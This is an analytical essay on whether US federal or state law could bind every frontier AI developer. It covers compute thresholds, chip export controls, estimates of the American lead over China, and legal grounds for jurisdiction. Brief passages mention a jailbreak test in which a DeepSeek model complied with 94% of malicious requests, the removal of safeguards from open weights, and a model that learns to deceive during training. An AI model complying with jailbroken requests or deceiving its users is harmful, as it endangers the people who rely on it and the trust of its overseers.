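# Whether US law can bind every frontier AI developer

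## The argument that US law can bind the whole frontier

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten firms, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. If no company elsewhere can match them, Congress, or even the California legislature, could set rules for the whole frontier without a treaty. That would be unusual for a technology whose effects cross borders, and the argument depends on several claims that could each be wrong.

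The clearest published form of the argument is *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an AI developer that such rules would cover. It proposes that democracies stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies. Autocracies would then reach powerful AI a few years later than otherwise, and democracies could use this "buffer" to build it more carefully while still finishing well ahead. The race among companies inside the democracies could come under "a common legal framework", a mixture of industry standards and regulation. Amodei puts the chip restrictions before the rules because he expects authoritarian countries to keep going if democratic ones slow down by themselves. He claims only that this would slightly moderate the pace for a few years at most, because after that the autocracies will make their own chips.

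One of Amodei's examples shows why the framework has to cover every developer. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block answers useful for making biological weapons, and on some models these filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model for customers. A competitor that drops its filters saves that money. Amodei doubts that any single company can solve this problem by behaving well. By the same reasoning, a rule that binds most developers is worth much less than one that binds all of them, because it gives a cost advantage to those it doesn't cover.

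The claim about American law is narrower than Amodei's, which concerns democracies. The essay *America First* makes it most bluntly. It appeared shortly after *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter about slowing AI progress. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore set the pace alone, though it admits that the answer is speculation. Fortune made an even narrower argument about California in 2025, suggesting that the state might set the standard for AI oversight by regulating OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "at home".

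The claim that US law can bind every frontier developer is narrower than Amodei's and easier to refute, because a single frontier developer in Paris or Seoul would disprove it but not his. But acting on it would require only one legislature, while acting on his may require several governments to agree.

### Compute, weights and chips

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights: specialised chips in data centres work through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers as they go. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that this takes, and the usual legal threshold is 10^26. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens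 of text then needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold.

Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is a poor one. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold but did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models of that type improve when they get more computing time to work on an answer, and the count excludes that computing because it happens after training. It is also unclear whether the count should include, for example, the computing used to produce artificial training data or a run that failed and had to restart. A statute cannot bind every frontier developer if its definition misses one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law apply to companies, for instance based on their yearly spending on AI research.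 California's law combines the compute threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, and analysts at Brookings report a worry that companies will deliberately stay just under one or the other.

Once a model is trained, its weights are a file. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that anyone who has the file can copy it in seconds and send it across the world. Most American frontier developers keep their best weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can comply with an order to change or withdraw a model. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and anyone can download and run them. Users can then remove any safeguards the developer built in, and the developer cannot recall the copies even if ordered to.

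US export controls require a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to certain countries, especially China. They give Washington some influence over who reaches the frontier, because American companies design the most capable chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes three ways around them. The first is smuggling. Federal prosecutors, for example, charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The second is renting chips abroad. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres. As of May 2026 the rules did not prevent this, because they covered the sale of chips but not remote use. The third is distillation, in which a company collects an American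 model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, without needing the American model's weights. Anthropic gains commercially if Washington closes all three routes, which is a reason to check its account of how much they matter.

The argument also depends on a distinction between rules on building models and rules on using them. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the industry into layers. Companies use compute to train models, which they and others then use in applications. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 regulates applications. Alexander says it requires schools, hospitals and businesses that let AI make decisions about people to assess the AI for discrimination every year. A state can enforce such a rule against a local hospital no matter who built the model. A rule on building models is harder to enforce from a distance because it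 has to reach the developer itself, including what the company does with a model that it uses internally and never sells. Koonin accepts that rules on use are feasible and already in place. His doubts are about rules on development, which are the rules that the argument about binding the whole frontier concerns.

### Four premises

The American version of the argument runs as follows.

1. Every frontier developer is in the United States, and for some time no frontier developer will arise elsewhere.
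2. Federal or state law has authority over what these companies do.
3. The companies cannot escape that authority at acceptable cost.
4. Lawmakers are willing to use it despite rivalry with China.

Conclusion: an American legislature can bind every frontier developer in the world, and will.

Premise 1 combines a claim about today with a forecast. If the claim about today is wrong, US law binds only the American developers at the frontier and puts them at a disadvantage. If only the forecast is wrong, the law works until a foreign developer catches up. In Anthropic's paper, policy can decide whether the forecast comes true. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the government has closed the gaps in the export controls, and the few leading labs are all American. In the other, Chinese developers trail by a few months, and whether they are at the frontier depends on how "frontier" is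 defined.

Much of the disagreement over this premise is also about definition. Amodei counts only the few developers who build the best models, while Koonin counts everyone who builds capable ones. Koonin describes frontier development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, but his example of a training run that no inspector could spot is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, which the arithmetic above puts far below 10^26. An opinion piece from AEI, a Washington think tank, challenges the premise more directly. It suggests that a Chinese model released in June 2026 may equal Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity, and it cites reports that the developer trained the model on Chinese-made chips. If both claims hold, tighter export controls would not make the premise true. But the article presents both claims tentatively, and a model that equals Mythos at cybersecurity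 may still trail it in other fields.

Premise 2 could hold for Congress but fail for the states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt (displace) state AI laws that it regards as too burdensome (Kim and O'Brien 2026, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the request covers state laws on "AI development", because the White House considers development inherently interstate, but leaves states their powers over matters such as fraud and child protection. If Congress did this without imposing duties of its own, every frontier developer could be based in the United States and none would face a rule written for frontier AI.

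If premise 3 is false, the law binds only the companies that choose to stay within its reach. Koonin contrasts AI labs with banks. A bank supervisor has leverage because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI lab that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". On relocation, Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property to escape American control, and that the president could block the move with export controls and emergency economic powers. On that view, AI companies would find it about as hard to escape supervision as banks do, though for different reasons. Distribution and open-sourcing need separate answers, because a company can spread its training across several countries or publish its weights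 without moving its headquarters.

Premise 4 is about politics, and the evidence for it is mixed. If it is false, the legal power exists but nobody uses it. Amodei himself writes that American policymakers have largely rejected both chip controls and the kind of regulation he wants. Koonin's account of federal policy up to June 2026 supports this. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with government evaluators, and its text rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. But the legislatures of California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety practices, which Amodei supports as a first step. Some American lawmakers are therefore willing to impose light duties, but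 that falls well short of showing that any would impose heavy ones.

Premises 1 and 4 are also connected. Anthropic expects that a close race with China would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. If so, a shrinking American lead would make it less likely that all frontier developers stay American, and would also make lawmakers less willing to act while they still are.

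### What it takes to bind a developer

A law binds a developer when it creates an enforceable duty that the developer cannot avoid without unacceptable losses. Voluntary commitments fail this test because nobody can enforce them. Besides relocating to another country, a developer could avoid a duty by, for example, training its next model abroad or keeping that model just below a legal threshold.

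The phrase "at acceptable cost" makes binding a matter of degree. A company that cares only about cost complies when complying costs less than both the cheapest way to avoid the duty and the expected penalty, which is the penalty for breaking the law multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The same company in the same place may therefore obey a duty to publish a safety plan but spend heavily to avoid a duty to stop training for a year. Whether American law can bind the frontier thus depends on how heavy the duty is.

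Even if US law bound every frontier developer, it would not prevent every harm. A company can meet all its legal duties and still release a model that someone misuses, and a thief can copy weights from a company that obeyed every rule. The law's hold on a given capability can also be temporary. If American models reach a dangerous capability L months before the best model from anywhere else, US law governs that capability for those L months. Afterwards, a developer outside its reach has the capability too, and it is still as dangerous even though the frontier has moved on. Koonin similarly argues that domestic oversight can make companies within a jurisdiction transparent and accountable but cannot constrain development worldwide.

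Those months can still be valuable, because they let defenders repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, including the makers of the Firefox browser, who by Anthropic's account fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic staged this release voluntarily, but a binding law could require every frontier developer to do the same, including those that would otherwise choose not to.

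Critics of the argument mainly object that companies, or the work that matters, will move to wherever the rules are laxer, and that American rules will hold back only American developers because China will not be bound. A writer in Lawfare reports that many in Washington regard such regulation as unilateral disarmament, and replies that China has had its own AI rules since 2021. *America First* suggests that American law could affect Chinese developers even though it cannot command them. If they advance largely by training on the output of American models, slower American releases would slow them too. The evidence offered for that dependence is a handful of social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate.

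## Which developers are at the frontier, and where they are

The highest-scoring public AI models in late 2026 come from American companies, and Chinese developers match them some months later. Whether every frontier developer is American depends on the definition of "frontier developer", which could mean the developer with the best current model, every developer that trains above some amount of compute, or every developer whose model can cause a particular serious harm.

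### What counts as the frontier

If the frontier means the best current model, it is American by a clear margin. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index in late November 2026 with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

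The margin looked much smaller in the summer. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, as practically equal to Anthropic's best at a fraction of the cost. The measured gap has since widened, partly because Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Businessweek also ran its own experiment, in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, but the task was too easy to reveal much of a gap. Most of the models got everything to work, and the main difference was the price, which was $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

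A compute threshold gives a less certain answer. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard training chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose a large training run achieves 40% of that. Reaching the usual legal threshold then takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 30,000 H100s running for a little over three months. A rich company outside the United States could do this if it could get the chips. But a developer can also compete well below the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours recalls in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. By DeepSeek's published figures, the base model underneath it uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion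 tokens. At six operations per weight and token, that makes 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

Newer Chinese models may have crossed 10^26. Outsiders can do this calculation only when a developer publishes both figures, and Anthropic observes that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models proprietary. A fixed threshold will also cover more developers every year as chips improve, including developers who get no closer to the best model. So even if every company above 10^26 is American today, foreign companies will probably cross it too.

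If the frontier means the ability to do a particular harm, the premise is true at first and then becomes permanently false. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, a Chinese equivalent was due between August and November. In early November, 80,000 Hours still expected one "within months", while the AEI article discussed earlier suggested that one might have existed since June. For this capability, the premise is either already false or about to become false.

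It may be hard to tell when that happens. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests can also be dangerous at a lower level of capability. In a US government test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

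### Where the leading developers are

| Developer | Incorporated in | Main research site | Place of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | United States | San Francisco | Mostly United States |
| Anthropic | United States | San Francisco | Mostly United States |
| Google | United States | Mountain View, California; London (Google DeepMind) | Worldwide, with a large share in the United States |
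| Meta | United States | Menlo Park, California | Mostly United States |
| xAI | United States | Palo Alto, California | Memphis area |
| Mistral | France | Paris | Mostly Europe |
| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou | Mostly China |
| Moonshot | China (operating company) | Beijing | Partly rented; few details public |
| Zhipu | China | Beijing | China and, reportedly, rented capacity elsewhere in Asia |
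| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | Hangzhou | China and, reportedly, Southeast Asia |
| Xiaomi | Cayman Islands | Beijing | Few details public |

The compute column is the least certain, since companies rent capacity and seldom list every site. Some of the American companies also use data centres abroad, and Google does much of its research in London, but all five have an American parent. A rule for companies "incorporated in China" would miss Alibaba and Xiaomi, which are incorporated elsewhere. This is one reason US export rules use the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters.

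Mistral is the only developer in the table that is neither American nor Chinese. Anthropic writes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing the frontier. If that's right, Chinese developers are the near-term threat to the premise that US law can bind every frontier developer, and the size of that threat depends on how far behind they are.

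### How long the lead is

Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. A lead in months is the time between the date an American model first reached a certain score and the date the best Chinese model reached it. Estimates disagree only about how large the lead is, partly because they compare different things.

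In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier. In September Mozilla estimated three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Both estimates cover open-weight models from any country, so they could overstate China's lag if its best models are proprietary. The UK institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. Anthropic's May estimate of "at least several months" is about general capability, and Anthropic calls such estimates uncertain.

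Later estimates of the lead are around six and a half months. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, gives six to seven. All three may rely on Epoch's measurements, which would make them one estimate. They suggest that the lead has grown since May, but Epoch's May figure covered a different group of models, so the growth could be smaller than it looks.

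*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, claims that the performance gap has shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap that small can coexist with a lag of several months. If the best American score on a test rose from 90 to 93 over the past six months and a Chinese model has just reached 90, that model is about 3 percent and six months behind. The lag in months matters more for the reach of American law because it shows how long only American companies have a given capability.

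All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If an American company uses a stronger model internally for three months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival releases its own immediately, the American company's true lead is three months longer than the measured one.

### How much more compute the United States has

80,000 Hours estimates that American AI computing power is roughly 16 times China's. A study that Anthropic cites projects a ratio of about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions on China's access to American compute. Anthropic also cites a comparison of product plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which are ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. That comparison covers only those two companies' output, so it leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers already use and the chips that Google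 and Amazon make for themselves.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that US firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. This is the most lopsided figure but the least useful for locating developers, because the shares appear to sort chips by who made them. An Nvidia chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia would then count as American capacity, although a Chinese developer is training on it.

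Even a reliable compute ratio can't be converted directly into a lead in months. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, and both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest run. A country with a sixteenth of the other's compute would then be two years behind, because 4 × 4 = 16. The measured gap is closer to six months, so Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as concentrating their chips on fewer projects, using them more efficiently, or learning from American models.

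### What could shorten or lengthen the lead

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if its labs couldn't follow American ones. It calls this following "drafting" rather than "distillation", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese labs train on American models' outputs, but they also buy similar training data more cheaply, adopt methods that American labs have already proven, read their blog posts and sometimes steal their secrets. The figure is one analyst's estimate of something nobody can observe, so it gives only a rough idea of how much these channels matter. American developers could close only some of them. They can't stop Chinese labs from reading their blog posts, but they can block accounts that harvest outputs or hide their models' intermediate reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the hidden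 reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek.

The other big influence is the supply of chips, and American policy on it has moved in both directions within a year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, dropped its presumption against licensing certain chips for China. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Licence applications are normally confidential, but in November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published them. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Straits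 Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so on the assumptions above, the 75,000 chips approved for Alibaba could have completed a 10^26 training run in under six weeks. But none of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. Nvidia says that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Licensed sales of these chips therefore explain very little of how close Chinese developers are to the frontier now. They could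 matter later, because Nvidia chose to stop and could resume shipments if the licences remain available.

Smuggling is harder to measure because only the cases that someone uncovers become public. Besides the $2.5 billion server case described earlier, Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips barred from export to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions restricted Nvidia B300 chips in a data centre that China Telecom used. In November BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of supplying restricted chips to China, to its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. These cases don't establish a total, so the accuracy of a ratio such as 16 to 1 depends on a guess about the number of undeclared chips.

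The largest recent change concerns rented compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the growth of this practice to a rule of October 2023. The rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out their computing power. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought large numbers of chips and served Chinese customers remotely.

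BIS released an interim rule meant to stop this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

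"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Reaching 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, so 750 such chips would need more than ten years. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips from one data centre for smaller experiments, but not enough to train a model above the threshold. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a big cluster across several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one.

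The rule already seems to be having an effect. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it lacks chips. The effect on the lead will take longer to appear, because models released this winter may have finished training before the rule existed.

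It is less clear that the rule is lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. If a court struck the rule down, Chinese developers could rent large clusters again unless Congress had acted first.

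Congress may tighten chip export controls through the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to include three measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, while Eastland's later report says it would last at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track chips sent overseas. The Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making equipment, including equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies, though negotiators replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a licence requirement. Congress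 had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

Some analysts doubt that controlling chips can preserve a lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms rather than more hardware, and that DeepSeek succeeded this way. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which themselves need compute, so a company with more chips also tends to find more improvements. This explains why a chip shortage slows a developer down, but not why it would stop one from catching up to a level that others have already reached. American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. The evidence therefore suggests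 that a lead is temporary, but that policy can change how long it lasts. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they cut off both illicit compute and distillation.

### A capability reached in January

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an American company finishes a model that can break into a power grid's control systems without help. Suppose also that a US statute already requires any American developer with such a model to keep its weights secure and give access only to vetted users. Two other American companies reach the same capability, one in February and one in March, and the statute covers them too.

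If the American lead is 4 months, a Chinese developer has an equivalent model on 1 May 2027, and from then on the statute no longer covers every developer with the capability. If the lead is 18 months, this happens on 1 July 2028. Theft of weights from one of the American companies would bring either date forward.

The difference grows if lawmakers act only after the capability appears. If the lead is L months and a law takes effect d months after the first American model has the capability, the law covers every holder for L − d months, or not at all if d is larger than L. If the law takes six months to pass and come into force, a lead of 18 months allows a year of full coverage, while a lead of 4 months allows none. At today's estimated lead of six and a half months, full coverage would last about two weeks. To bind every holder of a dangerous capability, a legislature therefore needs rules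 in place before the first company reaches it.

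## The legal grounds on which a country can regulate a developer

To regulate an AI developer, a country needs legal authority over it. Lawyers distinguish the authority to make a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to enforce it (enforcement jurisdiction). Prescriptive jurisdiction concerns whose conduct a country's law may cover. Enforcement jurisdiction concerns what officials can do to someone who disobeys, such as search an office, seize money or make an arrest. Countries often make rules about conduct abroad, but under international law their officials can't enforce those rules on another country's territory without that country's consent.

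In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, refused a summons to come home and testify at a criminal trial. US marshals could not arrest him in Paris, but Congress had passed a law requiring citizens abroad to answer such summonses, so a court fined him $60,000, to be taken from property he had left in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1932. A large AI developer in California has far more to lose than Blackmer did, since most of its staff, data centres and money are in places where American officials can act. A developer in Hangzhou with no American assets could ignore the same order.

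### Grounds for making a rule

*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a paper on financial surveillance, lists the usual justifications for regulating beyond a country's borders: effects within the country, nationality, protection of the state, and access to the market. A country needs none of these to regulate what happens on its own soil, no matter who does it. If a French company trained a model in a Texas data centre, American law could cover that training run.

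Where work takes place is less clear when it runs on remote servers. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place in the cloud. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) report in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. A frontier training run is easier to locate, since it needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings with known addresses.

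Nationality lets a country regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, as in Blackmer v. United States. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. A subsidiary incorporated in London is therefore British even if an American parent owns all of it, and the United States usually has to regulate it through the parent.

The effects ground covers foreign conduct that causes harm at home. In 1945 a federal appeals court held that a Canadian aluminium company had broken American antitrust law by joining a cartel with European producers, because the members had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so. The case for regulating on this ground would be strong if a foreign model attacked American hospitals, but weak if a developer had only trained a model that could one day do so.

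Market access is a simpler ground. A country can set conditions for selling things to its residents, so a Japanese carmaker has to meet American crash standards for the cars it sells in the United States, but not for those it sells only in Japan.

American export law also uses a more unusual ground, control that follows a product. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under the rule because its makers used American software or machines, even if neither buyer nor seller is American. In 2020 Washington used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. TSMC had little choice because it depended on American equipment and customers.

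### When American statutes apply abroad

Congress can regulate a good deal of foreign conduct, but American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares on an Australian exchange sued under US securities law, alleging that its subsidiary in Florida had manipulated its accounts. The Supreme Court ruled against them because it found no sign that Congress had meant the provision to apply abroad. The alleged fraud in Florida did not make the case domestic, because the provision concerned purchases and sales of shares, which had taken place in Australia.

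*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps. A court first asks whether Congress clearly indicated that the statute applies abroad. If it did not, the court asks what the statute focuses on and whether the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States. In this case, European governments had sued a tobacco company under RICO, a law against organised crime, accusing it of taking part in money laundering. The Court found that RICO applies abroad to some crimes, because Congress built it on a list of other offences, some of which expressly cover foreign conduct. But it also held that private plaintiffs could sue only over injuries within the United States, which means that one part of a statute can apply abroad while another does not.

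The wording of an AI law therefore matters even when the company is American. Suppose Congress forbids "releasing" a dangerous model without a safety test, and an American company trains one in Virginia but releases it only in Singapore, through a subsidiary there. A court might decide that the law focuses on release, which happened abroad. The training in Virginia would then not help the government's case, just as the fraud in Florida did not help the Australian shareholders'. A ban on *training* such a model without safeguards would cover the work in Virginia wherever the company released it.

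Congress can also close a gap after a court finds one. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on employment discrimination did not protect an American who worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. Later that year Congress extended the ban to US citizens working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies under American control, except where compliance would break local law. Congress could use similar wording for the foreign subsidiaries of AI developers.

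### What a rule can attach to

A statute also has to specify what it regulates, which could be a use of AI, a model, a training run or a company. Rules on use, such as Colorado's, are the easiest to enforce but can be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk assessments for AI involved in hiring. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm picks who sees the advertisement. Rules on use can also apply too late. If a model has learned to deceive people during training, a hospital that buys it may be deceived and has little chance of noticing.

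Rules on models and training runs usually rely on training compute, a measure whose weaknesses are described earlier. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design may take only 10^24 in another that does more computing each time it answers. But rules on training runs have a jurisdictional advantage, because a run happens in a particular data centre, while copies of the finished model can be in many countries at once. The country where the data centre stands can regulate the run even if the company is foreign.

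A legislature could instead name a dangerous capability and regulate any model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for the capability, because finding it would bring them under the law.

One proposal would regulate AI companies based on their spending. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal compares these developers to banks rather than drug makers, because they keep running and changing their models after release. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous through something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank's safe product, however, can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail.

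Some dangers of frontier AI don't come from any single model, which is a reason to regulate the company. A developer could guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It could combine a very capable model that lacks dangerous biological data with a much weaker one that has it. Regulating the company also saves officials from deciding when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report at fixed intervals on whatever it is training, storing or using.

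An obvious way for a developer to avoid a spending threshold is to divide its research among several companies that each stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, for example in bankruptcy and banking, and that with so few developers at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice. This is persuasive within the United States, but if one of the companies is in London, Congress would be wise to state explicitly that the London company's spending counts toward the threshold.

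A spending threshold can miss cheap but dangerous models, and this objection is harder to answer. A law with a $1 billion threshold wouldn't cover a company that builds a model on a $200 million budget, even if the model helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They argue only that the largest developers would still create risks, so rules for them would remain necessary. A company-based law could therefore cover everyone who builds the best models and still miss a developer whose model has a particular dangerous capability.

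### Six developers

The table shows which of these grounds Congress could use if it wanted to regulate each of six hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Ground for a US rule | What the statute has to cover | Means of enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company training in Virginia | Territory and nationality | Training, or the company as a whole | Inspections, court orders, fines, prosecution |
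| US company using a model only internally, in the US | Territory and nationality | Development or internal use, as well as release | The same, but officials need a right of access to learn about the model |
| Its British subsidiary training in London | Nationality of the parent | Foreign companies under American control | Orders to the parent and fines on it |
| Foreign company selling to Americans online | Market access and effects | Sales and services to people in the US | Blocking sales and payments, seizing US assets |
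| Foreign company selling nothing in the US but using US-designed chips | Control that follows the product | Supply of the chips, and conditions on their use | Refusing further chips and technical support |
| Foreign open-weight model that an American downloads | Territory for the American; at most effects for the developer | Hosting, downloading or using the model in the US | Action against American users and websites |

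Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of an American company, does much of its research in London. Congress could make the American parent liable for what the subsidiary does there, as it did in 2012 for American companies whose foreign subsidiaries dealt with Iran. But Britain can also regulate the laboratory because it is on British soil, and the two governments may disagree. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies on their territory to deliver anyway, and the administration lifted the ban within five months.

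The US has narrower authority over a foreign company that only uses US-designed chips. BIS can decide who receives the chips and attach conditions to a licence, but it can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre or stop a training run on chips already there. In January 2025 it issued a rule extending its control from the chips to the weights of certain closed models trained on them abroad. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

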